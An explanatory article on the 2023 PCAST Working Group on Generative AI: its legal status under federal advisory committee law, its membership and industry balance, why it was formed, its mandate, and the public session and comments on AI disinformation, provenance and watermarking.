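# The PCAST Working Group on Generative AI: Formation, Mandate and Membership

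## What was the working group, and who sat on it?

The PCAST Working Group on Generative AI was a group of nine scientists, engineers and technology executives who studied generative artificial intelligence for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). PCAST is made up mostly of non-government experts and advises the US president. Generative AI systems are trained on large data sets and produce text, images, video or other output from a prompt. PCAST announced the group in a notice of 13 May 2023, which named the physicist Laura Greene and the mathematician Terence Tao as co-leads. By the time the group presented its report in April 2024, it had a tenth member and was called the Working Group on Artificial Intelligence.

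### PCAST and its three chairs

*Public advocates, private advisors* (2024), a history of the council by researchers at Rice University, traces the idea of a standing committee of outside scientists to 1951, under Harry Truman, and dates PCAST itself to 1990, under George H.W. Bush. Each new president reconstitutes it. Joe Biden did so on 27 January 2021, a week after taking office, through *Executive Order 14007* (2021).

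Under that order, PCAST advises the president on policy affecting science, technology and innovation. It also advises on scientific and technical information needed for policy in other fields, such as the economy, education, public health and national security. The president appoints the members, who come from outside the federal government except for the president's science adviser and, if the adviser chooses to include one, the US chief technology officer. Members need no Senate confirmation (Thomas, Ambrose and Schwarber, *Biden Names President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2021). They receive travel expenses but no pay, and the Department of Energy provides the council's money and administrative support. The order capped membership at 26. Biden raised the cap to 32 in September 2021, and the council had 28 members while the working group was active.

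The order makes the science adviser, formally the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, one of PCAST's chairs. The same person usually directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The president must also pick one or two co-chairs from the non-government members. The order gives no reason for the science adviser's role, which is unusual because federal officials seldom lead advisory committees and more often attend them without a vote. *Public advocates, private advisors* tentatively attributes it to the precedent of the President's Science Advisory Committee, PCAST's Cold War forerunner. According to the same study, the science adviser also approves the subjects that PCAST takes up, after consulting the president and senior White House staff.

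On 15 January 2021, before his inauguration, Biden chose PCAST's two outside co-chairs, Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at the California Institute of Technology, and Maria Zuber, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Eric Lander, his first science adviser, became the third co-chair by virtue of his office, as did Arati Prabhakar when she later succeeded him as science adviser and OSTP director. Prabhakar missed the first public session on the working group's subject, on 19 May 2023, because she was at a G7 meeting in Japan. Arnold and Zuber ran it, according to the minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023).

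### The group's legal position

Section 4(b) of the White House order authorises PCAST, in consultation with the science adviser, to create standing subcommittees and ad hoc groups to assist the council and "provide preliminary information directly to the PCAST". Their work therefore goes to the council, not the president. The launch notice does not say which clause PCAST used, but this is the only one in the order that provides for such groups.

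That detail determines how much of the group's work the public could see. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) sets rules on openness and balance for committees of outsiders advising the US government. Its current text, the United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), requires such committees to announce their meetings, hold them in public, keep detailed minutes and let people inspect their working papers. PCAST is such a committee. The statutory definition of an advisory committee also extends to "any subcommittee or other subgroup", which could include PCAST's working groups, but only if the government established or used the body to obtain advice for the president or for a federal agency or officer.

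The General Services Administration (GSA), which administers FACA, based its rule for subcommittees on that second half. In the preamble to the rule, *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2001), GSA reasoned that a subcommittee reporting only to its parent committee does not advise the government. The parent gives the advice, so only the parent must follow FACA. GSA cited in support *National Anti-Hunger Coalition v. Executive Committee* (1983), a case about task forces that gathered facts and drafted preliminary reports for a presidential committee on cutting government costs. The court accepted that the task forces were closely involved in forming possible recommendations, but held that FACA did not cover them, because they were doing staff work for a committee the act already covered.

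GSA's earlier regulation applied every FACA requirement except the charter to subcommittees that did not function independently of their parent committees. The 2001 rule reversed this, and its provision on subcommittees, 41 CFR 102-3.35, was in force throughout the working group's life. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Management Regulation* (2017), it exempts subcommittees from FACA "in general" if they report to their parent committee and not directly to an agency or official. An agency may still choose to apply FACA to a particular subcommittee, and the agency that established the parent committee must approve the creation of any subcommittee. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, described the rule to Congress in the same terms a month before the group presented its report. GSA reissued its regulations in December 2025,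 so the current version, eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), did not govern the group.

The group therefore could not make or enforce rules. Neither could PCAST, because FACA limits advisory committees to giving advice and leaves decisions to the president or another federal officer. The group could draft recommendations, but they became formal advice to the president only when the full council adopted them, which it did unanimously in April 2024. PCAST members could also share their views with the president informally, without a council vote. A photograph in McKenzie (2024), *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research*, shows members briefing Biden on AI in September 2023, seven months before the council adopted the recommendations.

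The group could also meet in private. *Public advocates, private advisors* found that much of PCAST's drafting and internal debate takes place in its working groups, and that PCAST does not publish their meeting materials. The study describes these groups as reporting to OSTP, but under the order they report to PCAST. OSTP is a federal agency, and a subcommittee that advises an agency directly loses the exemption. The study's description probably refers to day-to-day management, since OSTP manages the council.

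The exemption has a limit. Under 41 CFR 102-3.145 (2010), a rule set by the General Services Administration (GSA), a subcommittee must meet in public if its parent committee will adopt its recommendations "without further deliberations". GSA explained in 2001 that a parent committee that "rubber-stamps" a subcommittee's advice deprives the public of any chance to follow the deliberation.

PCAST took up the group's report at a one-hour livestreamed meeting. The minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), show seven members from outside the group asking questions or commenting before the vote, and contain no proposal to change the text. The rule sets no minimum amount of deliberation, so this discussion probably satisfied it. However, the public did not see the group argue over a draft before the council discussed the finished report.

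### The members

The launch notice named nine people without giving their posts. The White House's *President Biden Announces Members of President's Council of Advisors* (2021) gave biographies of all nine in September 2021, and the group's own report, PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024), listed their posts in April 2024. The main posts are the same in both, so the table below also holds for May 2023.

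| Member | Post | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Laura Greene (co-lead) | Chief scientist, National High Magnetic Field Laboratory; professor of physics, Florida State University | Superconducting materials |
| Terence Tao (co-lead) | Professor of mathematics, University of California, Los Angeles | Pure and applied mathematics |
| Bill Dally | Chief scientist and senior vice president for research, NVIDIA | Computer hardware for parallel computing and AI |
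| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft | AI and its effects on society |
| Jon Levin | Dean, Graduate School of Business, Stanford University | Economics of industry and internet markets |
| Saul Perlmutter | Professor of physics, University of California, Berkeley; senior scientist, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | Cosmology |
| Bill Press | Professor of computer science and integrative biology, University of Texas at Austin | Computational biology and astrophysics |
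| Lisa Su | President and chief executive, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) | Semiconductors |
| Phil Venables | Chief information security officer, Google Cloud | Cybersecurity and risk |
| John Banovetz (listed by April 2024) | Executive vice president and chief technology officer, 3M | Chemistry and materials science |

All ten were already members of PCAST when the group began. Biden had announced them with the rest of the council in September 2021, and all ten attended the public meeting of May 2023. *Public advocates, private advisors* describes PCAST's typical working group as about ten people from outside government, led jointly by a PCAST member and one or two other experts, whereas this group consisted entirely of PCAST members. PCAST's published lists do not show when or why Banovetz joined.

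The working group also consulted other experts. PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024), the slides that Greene and Tao showed in April 2024, lists 21 of them. Five worked at OSTP, and five sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, a separate federal panel. Six are listed under universities. The rest came from elsewhere in the White House and from the BBC, Microsoft and Adobe.

Neither co-lead was an AI specialist. Greene is an experimental physicist known for her work on unconventional superconductors. She was president of the American Physical Society in 2017 and had long worked in science diplomacy and to support women in science. Tao holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. His work ranges from number theory to compressive sensing, a technique used in signal processing. PCAST gave no public reason for choosing them. The group's experts on AI were Horvitz, who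 had spent his career in AI research, and Dally, whose hardware designs underlie much of modern AI.

Greene and Tao could speak as researchers who might use AI tools and would have to check the output, and both did so at the April 2024 meeting. Tao pointed to formal verification, a technology that can check the correctness of mathematical arguments produced by people or AI tools. Greene was more doubtful about AI's usefulness in her own field. According to the minutes, she said that nobody working on correlated electron materials, the class she studies, believed Google DeepMind's discoveries would help identify new ones.

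Leading the working group involved a good deal of unpaid work. *Public advocates, private advisors* reports that the heads of PCAST's working groups schedule meetings, set the agenda and moderate the discussion. It estimates that leading a study takes tens of hours a week.

### Company members and the question of balance

Five of the nine original members worked at universities or research laboratories. The other four worked for companies that sell processors (NVIDIA and AMD) or AI services (Microsoft and Google). Banovetz, of 3M, brought the number of company employees to five, although 3M makes industrial and consumer goods and is not an AI vendor.

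Technology companies had a much larger share of seats on the working group than on PCAST as a whole. When Biden announced the council in 2021, Thomas and colleagues identified four members as coming from the information technology industry: Dally, Su, Horvitz and Venables. All four joined the working group, where they held four of the nine seats, compared with four of 28 on the full council. Assigning members by expertise tends to produce this result on a subject like AI, but the choice also left out other relevant expertise. Levin was the group's only social scientist. The launch notice listed bias and inequity among the risks, yet the group did not include Jennifer Richeson, a psychologist who studies racial bias, or Lisa Cooper, a physician who studies unequal treatment in health care.

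Under FACA, a committee's membership should be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions it performs, and safeguards should keep the appointing authority and special interests from inappropriately influencing its advice. In 2001, the General Services Administration declined to define balance closely and left agencies to judge it for themselves. Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that when the president creates a committee, the drafters of the founding order decide what counts as balance. Biden's order calls only for non-federal members with "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, and innovation".

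All of this applies to PCAST as a whole. The exemption that let the working group meet in private also freed it from the balance requirement. PCAST could therefore have filled the group entirely with company executives without breaking FACA, as long as the full council then deliberated on the group's work.

The ethics rules come from other laws and apply to members individually. PCAST members serve as special government employees, temporary appointees who keep their outside jobs. *Public advocates, private advisors* reports that they face looser conflict-of-interest rules than regular federal staff, and that each receives a waiver for financial conflicts, officially because the government's need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. Dally, Horvitz, Su and Venables could therefore advise on AI policy while working for companies with a direct stake in it. The arrangement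 was lawful, and the names of their employers were public.

No published criticism specifically of this group's company ties has come to light. The advocacy groups that responded to the launch notice had other concerns, at least at first. The Center for AI and Digital Policy replied within a day, quoting FACA's rules on open meetings and records and warning that PCAST should not treat a call for public comment lightly (CAIDP, 2023). Accountable Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for structural reform of the online information system, wrote to Greene, Tao and their colleagues in July. Its letter (Accountable Tech, 2023) opened by praising the Biden administration's leadership and mainly addressed three of the notice's five questions.

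When Congress passed FACA in 1972, a Senate committee warned that, without public scrutiny, advisory committees might influence federal decisions in ways that were not in the public interest (quoted in Stuessy and Marchsteiner). A group that drafts in private and draws nearly half its members from the industry under study is close to the case the senators had in mind. *Public advocates, private advisors*, however, argues that members speak more candidly behind closed doors, and that this candour can improve the advice.

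There was also a practical reason to include people from industry. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told PCAST in May 2023 that industry increasingly dominated AI research and hiring. A panel without industry members would have lacked first-hand knowledge of how firms build, secure and pay for these systems. In April 2024, for example, when Arnold asked how open-source models could be made secure, Dally answered that developers can sign them cryptographically so that users know nobody has altered them. The group's design partly offset industry's influence, since both co-leads were academics and the 18 council members outside the group had to agree to the report. PCAST also heard from critics of the industry. At the May 2023 meeting, the economist Daron Acemoglu said AI had developed in directions that did little for workers, which he partly blamed on the power of big technology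 companies.

The report called on Congress to fund the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme to give US researchers shared computing power, data and software. Interest and expertise are hard to separate in this recommendation. At the April 2024 meeting Dally said that funding NAIRR immediately was critical and warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI through underinvestment. His employer sells the kind of processors that such a programme needs. But academics without that stake wanted much the same thing. Li had told the council a year earlier that her team was campaigning for a national AI research effort. Greene, presenting the group's case for shared resources, said that open-source models would spare researchers "dependence on a few private technology companies", an outcome with little commercial appeal for Microsoft or Google. Without minutes of the drafting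 sessions, outsiders cannot tell whether the company members shaped the recommendation or simply agreed with it.

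## Why was it formed in May 2023?

In its launch notice, PCAST said it formed the working group because generative AI was advancing quickly. The technology could help scientists design drugs and materials, and help office workers write code. But people could use it to spread disinformation, impersonate others and make it harder for citizens to understand events. PCAST wanted the group to identify needs that existing federal work on AI had not met and to recommend to the president ways to meet them.

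PCAST had discussed AI with Biden on 4 April, and the White House was announcing new steps on AI every few weeks. This may explain why the working group started in May, though the notice gave no reason for the timing.

### What already existed

PCAST named five earlier efforts that the group would build on. None of them required an AI company to do anything.

- OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. It contains five principles: automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, should protect personal data, should come with notice and explanation, and should leave people a human alternative. As Miller (2023), in *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'*, noted, OSTP attached no specific enforcement actions.
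- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations can follow it to identify and manage the risks of AI systems, but they do so voluntarily.
- Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, which studied the opportunities and risks ahead and how AI development could reflect American democratic values.
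- The National AI Initiative rests on a law of 2020, which set federal priorities for AI and created an office to coordinate the government's work.
- The NAIRR task force, which Congress had also required, published a plan for the resource in January 2023. The resource itself did not yet exist.

OSTP published the Blueprint before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, told PCAST that a hundred million people tried the chatbot in its first two months. Its popularity helped set off a race among technology companies to release similar tools.

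Biden's first step on AI in 2023 was an executive order in February. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), he directed federal agencies to root out bias in the technologies they design and use, including AI. The order was binding on agencies but not on companies.

### The meeting of 4 April

PCAST had been preparing to see the president since early March. The Department of Energy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), a notice signed on 7 March, announced that the council might hold a closed meeting of about an hour with Biden at the White House on 30 March. Officials did not mention AI in the notice, but wrote that the meeting would be closed because part of the discussion was likely to involve matters kept secret for national defence or foreign policy.

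On 30 March the council held a public meeting on extreme weather, the public health workforce and transport research. PCAST's minutes show that in closed sessions around that meeting, members discussed topics for new working groups and prepared to talk to Biden about AI. They met him five days later. That meeting had probably been planned for 30 March, because PCAST's *2023 Meetings* lists his remarks under that date.

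At Biden's Summit for Democracy on 30 March, Prabhakar announced a NIST resource centre to help people use the risk framework and said the administration aimed to create the NAIRR. Ambrose (2023), in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*, quotes her as saying that "deep-pocketed companies" were driving leading-edge AI research and that the country also needed AI applications that served the public good.

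Biden spoke briefly to reporters before the 4 April meeting began (Biden, 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*). He said AI could help with disease and climate change but could also pose risks to society, the economy and national security. He looked forward to discussing "responsible innovation and appropriate guardrails", along with privacy, bias and disinformation. He said technology companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before making them public, but he announced no rule to enforce this.

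He then compared AI to social media, which he said had already shown the harm powerful technologies can do without safeguards, especially to young people's mental health. He asked Congress for a privacy law that would strictly limit the personal data companies collect, ban advertising targeted at children and make companies put health and safety first. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be."

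Russell Wald, of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, told Miller that the United States had taken a more "laissez-faire" approach to commercial AI than Europe. Italy had just temporarily blocked ChatGPT over data privacy, and European Union lawmakers were negotiating limits on high-risk systems. Wald did not expect Biden's remarks to change the American approach, but he thought they would draw more attention to AI. Rebecca Finley, who led the industry-backed Partnership on AI, said companies had always been responsible for the safety of their products, but she saw easy-to-use tools that could generate manipulative content and deepfakes as a new development.

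The discussion was private. MeriTalk's *Biden's Meeting with PCAST Keys on AI Tech* cites a White House official who said only that it concerned the risks and opportunities of AI for individuals, society and national security. PCAST's minutes for 30 March confirm that the meeting happened, and those for May record that members later discussed it in closed session. Neither set records what Biden or the members said, or whether anyone proposed a working group.

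### From April to the launch

A week later, on 11 April, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) opened a request for comment on AI accountability. NTIA is a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In its Federal Register notice (2023), it asked which measures, including audits, impact assessments, self-regulation and laws, could give outsiders reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective, ethical and safe. The request imposed no duties. NTIA received about 1,447 comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023), and planned to use them in a report with policy recommendations.

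By 25 April PCAST had put AI on the agenda for its May meeting. The Department of Energy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), a notice signed that day, announced sessions on how AI would affect science and society. It did not mention a working group.

On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials, including Prabhakar, met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Biden dropped by to repeat that companies should make sure their products are safe before releasing them. According to the White House readout (2023), the meeting covered how open companies should be about their systems, how to test those systems, and how to secure them against attack. The executives committed only to keep talking with the administration.

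The same day the White House announced three further measures:

- The National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes.
- Seven AI developers, NVIDIA and the four companies at the meeting among them, would let the public test their models at DEF CON, a computer security convention.
- The Office of Management and Budget would publish draft policy that summer on how federal agencies use AI. Once final, this policy would set requirements for agencies, though not for private developers.

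PCAST announced its working group nine days later, on Saturday 13 May.

### Did the April meeting lead to the group?

No published document links the group's formation to PCAST's 4 April meeting with President Biden. In the launch notice, PCAST did not mention the meeting or say that Biden had asked for the group. The evidence for a link is circumstantial. The council discussed the risks and opportunities of AI with Biden, scheduled public sessions on AI within three weeks, and launched the group within six.

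There is also evidence that the idea for the group came before the meeting with Biden. PCAST members discussed new working group topics in the same closed sessions in which they prepared to brief him on AI. The minutes do not name those topics, but AI could easily have been one of them. If so, the meeting may have confirmed an existing plan. Biden's role is harder to determine because Prabhakar had the power to approve PCAST's subjects, and he could have encouraged the group through her without leaving a public record.

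Most likely, PCAST was already moving towards AI before 4 April and Biden's interest helped turn the subject into a formal study. The meeting with company chiefs is less likely to have been the cause, since PCAST had scheduled its AI sessions at least nine days before it.

### Edits to the launch notice

PCAST changed the notice after 13 May, so the archived copy differs slightly from the original. The archived copy encourages people to answer three other federal requests for comment. One of them is OSTP's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which OSTP dated 23 May and published on 26 May, so the original notice could not have linked to it.

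An earlier copy of the notice confirms the change. Pierson (2023), in *PCAST Invites Public Comment on Generative AI*, pasted part of the notice into an American Statistical Association forum on 15 May. His copy lists only two requests, NTIA's and an OSTP request about software that employers use to monitor workers. It also gives no deadline for submissions, while the archived version gives 1 August. Another web post, which linked to the PCAST notice in the days before the May session, also lists two requests.

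The deadline may have changed more than once. *PCAST Discusses AI Implications*, a newsletter item from the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), gave it as 31 December 2023. Either PCAST first set that date and then brought it forward, or the newsletter was wrong.

The changes do not seem to affect the reasons for the launch. The five questions to the public are identical in Pierson's copy. ExecutiveGov (2023), a trade news site that covered the launch in May, described a nine-member group that would build on earlier federal work, including the NIST framework, the national security commission and the National AI Initiative. CAIDP also confirmed the date, writing on 14 May that the notice had gone up the day before. The text may have smaller edits elsewhere.

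### After the launch

OSTP's request of 23 May was much broader than PCAST's. Like NTIA, OSTP was collecting views, not setting rules. It posed 29 questions to inform a National AI Strategy covering safety, civil rights, democracy, jobs and public services, with answers due by 7 July. One question, about the challenges AI-generated content poses to elections and policymaking, overlapped directly with PCAST's request ten days earlier. OSTP listed five other requests whose answers it would use, but PCAST's was not among them.

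*Biden-Harris Administration Takes New Steps to Advance Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023), a White House fact sheet, announced the request and summarised the administration's recent work on AI, but did not mention the PCAST group. Biden met AI experts in San Francisco on 20 June. In the White House transcript, he recalls his meetings with PCAST and the company chiefs but does not mention the working group either. He told the experts that he had "a lot to learn" and asked the press to leave, so this discussion was private too.

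Two days later Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a second federal working group with almost the same name, the NIST Public Working Group on Generative AI. The two groups had different members and did different work.

| | PCAST group | NIST group |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 13 May 2023 | 22 June 2023 |
| Members | Nine members of PCAST, all presidential appointees | Technical experts from the public and private sectors, who volunteered through an online form |
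| Main product | Recommendations on policy | Guidance on using the NIST framework for generative AI |
| Intended users | The president, through PCAST | Organisations that develop or use generative AI |

This kind of guidance, which NIST calls a "profile", explains how to apply the general framework to one type of technology. Volunteers could help write it. The group would also support NIST's work on testing and measuring generative AI, including at DEF CON, and in the longer term look at uses in health, the environment and climate change. The group's guidance would be as voluntary as the framework itself, and NIST is a nonregulatory agency, as Reuters' *US to launch working group on generative AI, address its risks* (2023) noted. NIST's decision to write a profile supports PCAST's view that the existing work left needs unmet, since the five-month-old framework already required a supplement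 for generative AI.

On 21 July Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments. The companies agreed, among other things, to test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) again omitted the PCAST group from its summary of other work on AI.

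The companies made one commitment that bore directly on the group's subject, which was to develop watermarks or content provenance. Content provenance is information attached to a piece of media that shows where it came from and how it was changed. The commitment covered only sound and images, while PCAST had also asked about text. Under the full terms, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and all other models then released.

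The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* observed that nobody could enforce the commitments until then.

Eight more companies signed the voluntary commitments on 12 September 2023. That month, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Officials were already drafting the executive order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October. In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to sign the commitments.

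## What was it asked to do?

In the launch notice, PCAST asked the working group to assess the main opportunities and risks of generative AI and the gaps in existing federal work, and to advise on how to develop and deploy the technology "as equitably, responsibly, and safely as possible". PCAST began its public inquiry with one part of this broad mandate, the use of AI to deceive. It planned to consult experts from all sectors during the year, but set no date for the group's recommendations to the president.

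### From a broad mandate to five questions

PCAST saw benefits in medicine, where generative AI might advise healthcare professionals, as well as in science and office work.

The first harm it listed was deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and impersonation. Without safeguards, the technology could also deepen polarisation and worsen bias and inequity. It could also violate privacy and undermine intellectual property rights.

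PCAST then invited the public to suggest ways to promote beneficial uses and reduce risks. It especially welcomed answers to five questions, shortened here:

1. How can people get trustworthy information, and be certain that a piece of media comes from its claimed source?
2. What is the best response to malicious actors who use AI to manipulate citizens' beliefs?
3. Which technologies, policies and infrastructure could detect and counter AI-generated disinformation?
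4. How can the public still reach elected representatives without "AI-generated noise" drowning it out?
5. How can everyone, including leaders in science, politics, industry and education, learn to spot AI-generated misinformation, impersonation and manipulation?

All five questions concern deception or trust in information. None mentions drug design, medical advice, bias, privacy or intellectual property, although PCAST had raised each a few paragraphs earlier. People could still write about these subjects, because the general invitation covered all of generative AI.

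Tao described the same priority on his blog. He wrote that the group would study the effects of generative AI on science and society, but that its "initial focus" was how to detect, counteract and mitigate AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). He added that the remedies should not sacrifice freedom of speech, a condition that does not appear in PCAST's questions.

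Tao also wrote that the group might later ask about other aspects of generative AI, and PCAST left the same possibility open in its notice. PCAST went on to request public input on nutrition research and groundwater, but its list of posts shows no second request on AI. The group's later report on AI in research answered a request in the October 2023 order, according to FABBS's *PCAST Report on AI Features Social Sciences* (2024).

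PCAST's notice did not mention that people might lose control of advanced AI or that AI might cause human extinction. One reader who reposted Tao's announcement before the May session remarked that the group did not seem to be specifically about existential risk, "but maybe it will come up?" The minutes do not show any of the six invited speakers raising it in their talks that week, but they do not record what anyone said in the question periods.

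### The public session of 19 May

PCAST's first public session on the subject was closer to the broad mandate than to the five questions. It had two panels, "AI Enabling Science" and "AI Impacts on Society". This account of the talks follows PCAST's minutes unless another source is named.

Anima Anandkumar, of the California Institute of Technology and NVIDIA, spoke first. Her team had trained a language model on the known genomes of viruses and bacteria instead of text. The team then trained it on coronavirus variants from the first year of the pandemic, and it predicted variants that emerged later, including delta and omicron. Anandkumar said the model had also generated variants that had not yet appeared, which could help researchers develop vaccines and drugs.

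Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, described AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure in seconds. Finding one by experiment can take years. DeepMind had put predictions for about 200 million proteins in a free database, and biologists were using them to look for drugs and to design enzymes that break down plastic.

COSSA reported that Fei-Fei Li, of Stanford, stressed using AI to help people work, and not to replace them. Researchers at her institute had found that generative AI raised the productivity of contact centre workers by 14% on average, and that the least skilled gained most.

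The second panel was more cautious. Sendhil Mullainathan, of the University of Chicago, said ChatGPT cited articles that did not exist and had once invented a sexual harassment scandal about a law professor. He thought such falsehoods were hard to eliminate. Researchers had established ways to evaluate older AI models that learn from labelled examples, but still had to work out how to evaluate generative ones.

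The five questions mostly concern people who set out to deceive. Mullainathan's examples show a gap, because a chatbot can also mislead its users when nobody intends it to. A blogger's reply to Tao on 15 May, Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Re* (2023), had made the related complaint that developers had built systems that generate probable responses, whereas journalism and scholarship need evidence and logical support for each statement.

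Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist, warned that errors could compound as language models write more of the posts and articles online, because their mistakes enter the data that developers use to train the next models. He suggested designing models that give reliability scores and accurate sources with their answers, but said existing models could not do this. He also said that digital technologies had automated many tasks since about 1980 without creating enough new ones for the people who lost their jobs, and he was concerned by early evidence that AI could do the same.

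Sarah Kreps, of Cornell, addressed PCAST's questions most directly. Her experiments had shown that most people could not tell AI-written text from human writing. When she asked what made an AI-written story seem human, people pointed to its quotes, specific details and supporting evidence, all of which a model can make up. According to the slides for her talk, *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation* (Kreps, 2023), the risk is that people will believe everything "or worse, nothing at all".

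### Kreps's experiment with legislators

Kreps also presented evidence on the fourth question, about contact with elected representatives. She was worried about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support for a cause. Her example was a 2017 consultation by the Federal Communications Commission on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Kreps and her Cornell colleague Douglas Kriner give the figures in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. An organised campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million comments, and one college student who supported net neutrality submitted 7 million with an automated script. Only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique, so the manipulation was easy to detect. A language model can word every message differently, which removes that clue.

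In a 2020 field experiment, published in *New Media & Society* in March 2023, Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators would notice that letters were written by AI. Cornell students first wrote letters on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. According to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023), the researchers trained GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, on 12 letters, one left-wing and one right-wing for each issue. GPT-3 then produced 100 letters for each position on each issue. A computer program sent the human and AI letters to about 7,200 state legislators in 32,398 emails, an average of between four and five per legislator.

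The researchers then compared how often the legislators replied, reasoning that a busy office would answer real constituents before robotic or nonsensical messages. Legislators replied to 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the AI letters, a small but statistically significant difference.

The two reply rates were virtually identical on gun control and health. The AI letters did slightly better on education, though the difference was not statistically significant. They did about four percentage points worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

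The minutes describe the letters as also going to members of Congress, but both published accounts give results only for state legislators.

A reply shows that an office thought a letter worth answering, or answered it as a matter of routine, but not that the letter changed anyone's vote or priorities. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that fake letters could already get replies from legislators' offices almost as often as real ones in 2020, which is narrower than the fear that AI could set the political agenda. GPT-3 was also out of date by the time Kreps spoke, and newer models would probably have done better.

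Some legislators did spot fakes. One noticed that "Rebecca Johnson" called herself a single father in an email. Others looked for local details, or represented districts so small that they could recognise a false name. Kreps and Kriner thought members of Congress, who represent far more people, would find it harder to spot fakes. They suggested that politicians rely more on polls and town meetings, and Kreps told PCAST that a phone call was safer than an email, even though AI can clone voices. She also suggested that recipients could use a language model to filter out inauthentic messages and summarise the rest.

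### How the public could respond

PCAST accepted emailed submissions of up to five pages, which had to offer "actionable ideas" and contain no proprietary information. Respondents seem to have worked to the 1 August deadline rather than the December date in the COSSA newsletter. The American Statistical Association dated its submission 18 July, the Center for Democracy & Technology 31 July and the advocacy group Public Knowledge 1 August.

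PCAST did not promise to reply to everyone, but said it might invite contributors to present their ideas to the group. Although the group met in private, the submissions were public. PCAST (2023) explained in a cover note to comments received that summer that it treats all public comments as public documents because it operates under FACA.

In its statement of 14 May, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked PCAST to respond meaningfully to the proposals it received. CAIDP also objected to the notice's language about balancing innovation and harm, though the published excerpts do not include its reasons. It proposed the Universal Guidelines for AI as a basis for policy and promised to answer the five questions in detail later.

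Public Knowledge (2023) was more willing to weigh benefits against harms. It argued that most disinformation is constitutionally protected speech and that AI has many good uses, so lawmakers should regulate particular applications rather than the technology itself. But it did not trust companies to police themselves, since many of the same firms had failed to protect privacy or control hate speech under earlier voluntary standards. It favoured an expert federal agency for digital platforms, which could perhaps also cover AI.

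### Where the submissions disagreed

**Tracing the source of media.** The organisations liked content provenance but differed on how far to take it. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Comments to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Working Group* (2023) praised a voluntary scheme that lets photographers attach a record of an image's origin and edits. It warned the group against making such a standard mandatory, saying this would suppress lawful images by people who could not afford the tools, did not know about them, or would be in danger if someone traced the images to them.

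The American Statistical Association's *Response to the White House’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023) put more weight on verification. It called for a verified source for any claim with a significant effect on society, and suggested blockchain records or digital signatures that nobody could counterfeit. The Computing Community Consortium, which speaks for computing researchers, went further in the response it announced on 7 August, urging openness about every entity that contributes to a piece of media or text.

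Neither group explicitly asked for a law, so their disagreement with the Center for Democracy & Technology is partly about emphasis. But the center's point about safety applies to voluntary systems too. If audiences come to distrust media without a record of its origin, they will find it harder to believe a witness who must stay anonymous.

The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted developers to commit to using watermarks, hidden patterns that mark content as AI-generated. It accepted that people could evade them with open-source models or paraphrasing software, but thought watermarks would still catch a significant amount of AI content. The American Statistical Association called rules requiring watermarks a temporary fix at best, because foreign actors would ignore them and domestic ones would find loopholes. It preferred statistical methods, such as flagging news items that differ sharply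 from other coverage and grouping similar posts to reveal coordinated campaigns.

The statisticians' argument is more an objection to laws than to watermarks. They supported a voluntary standard for tagging AI content, and they conceded that their detection methods would also face an arms race.

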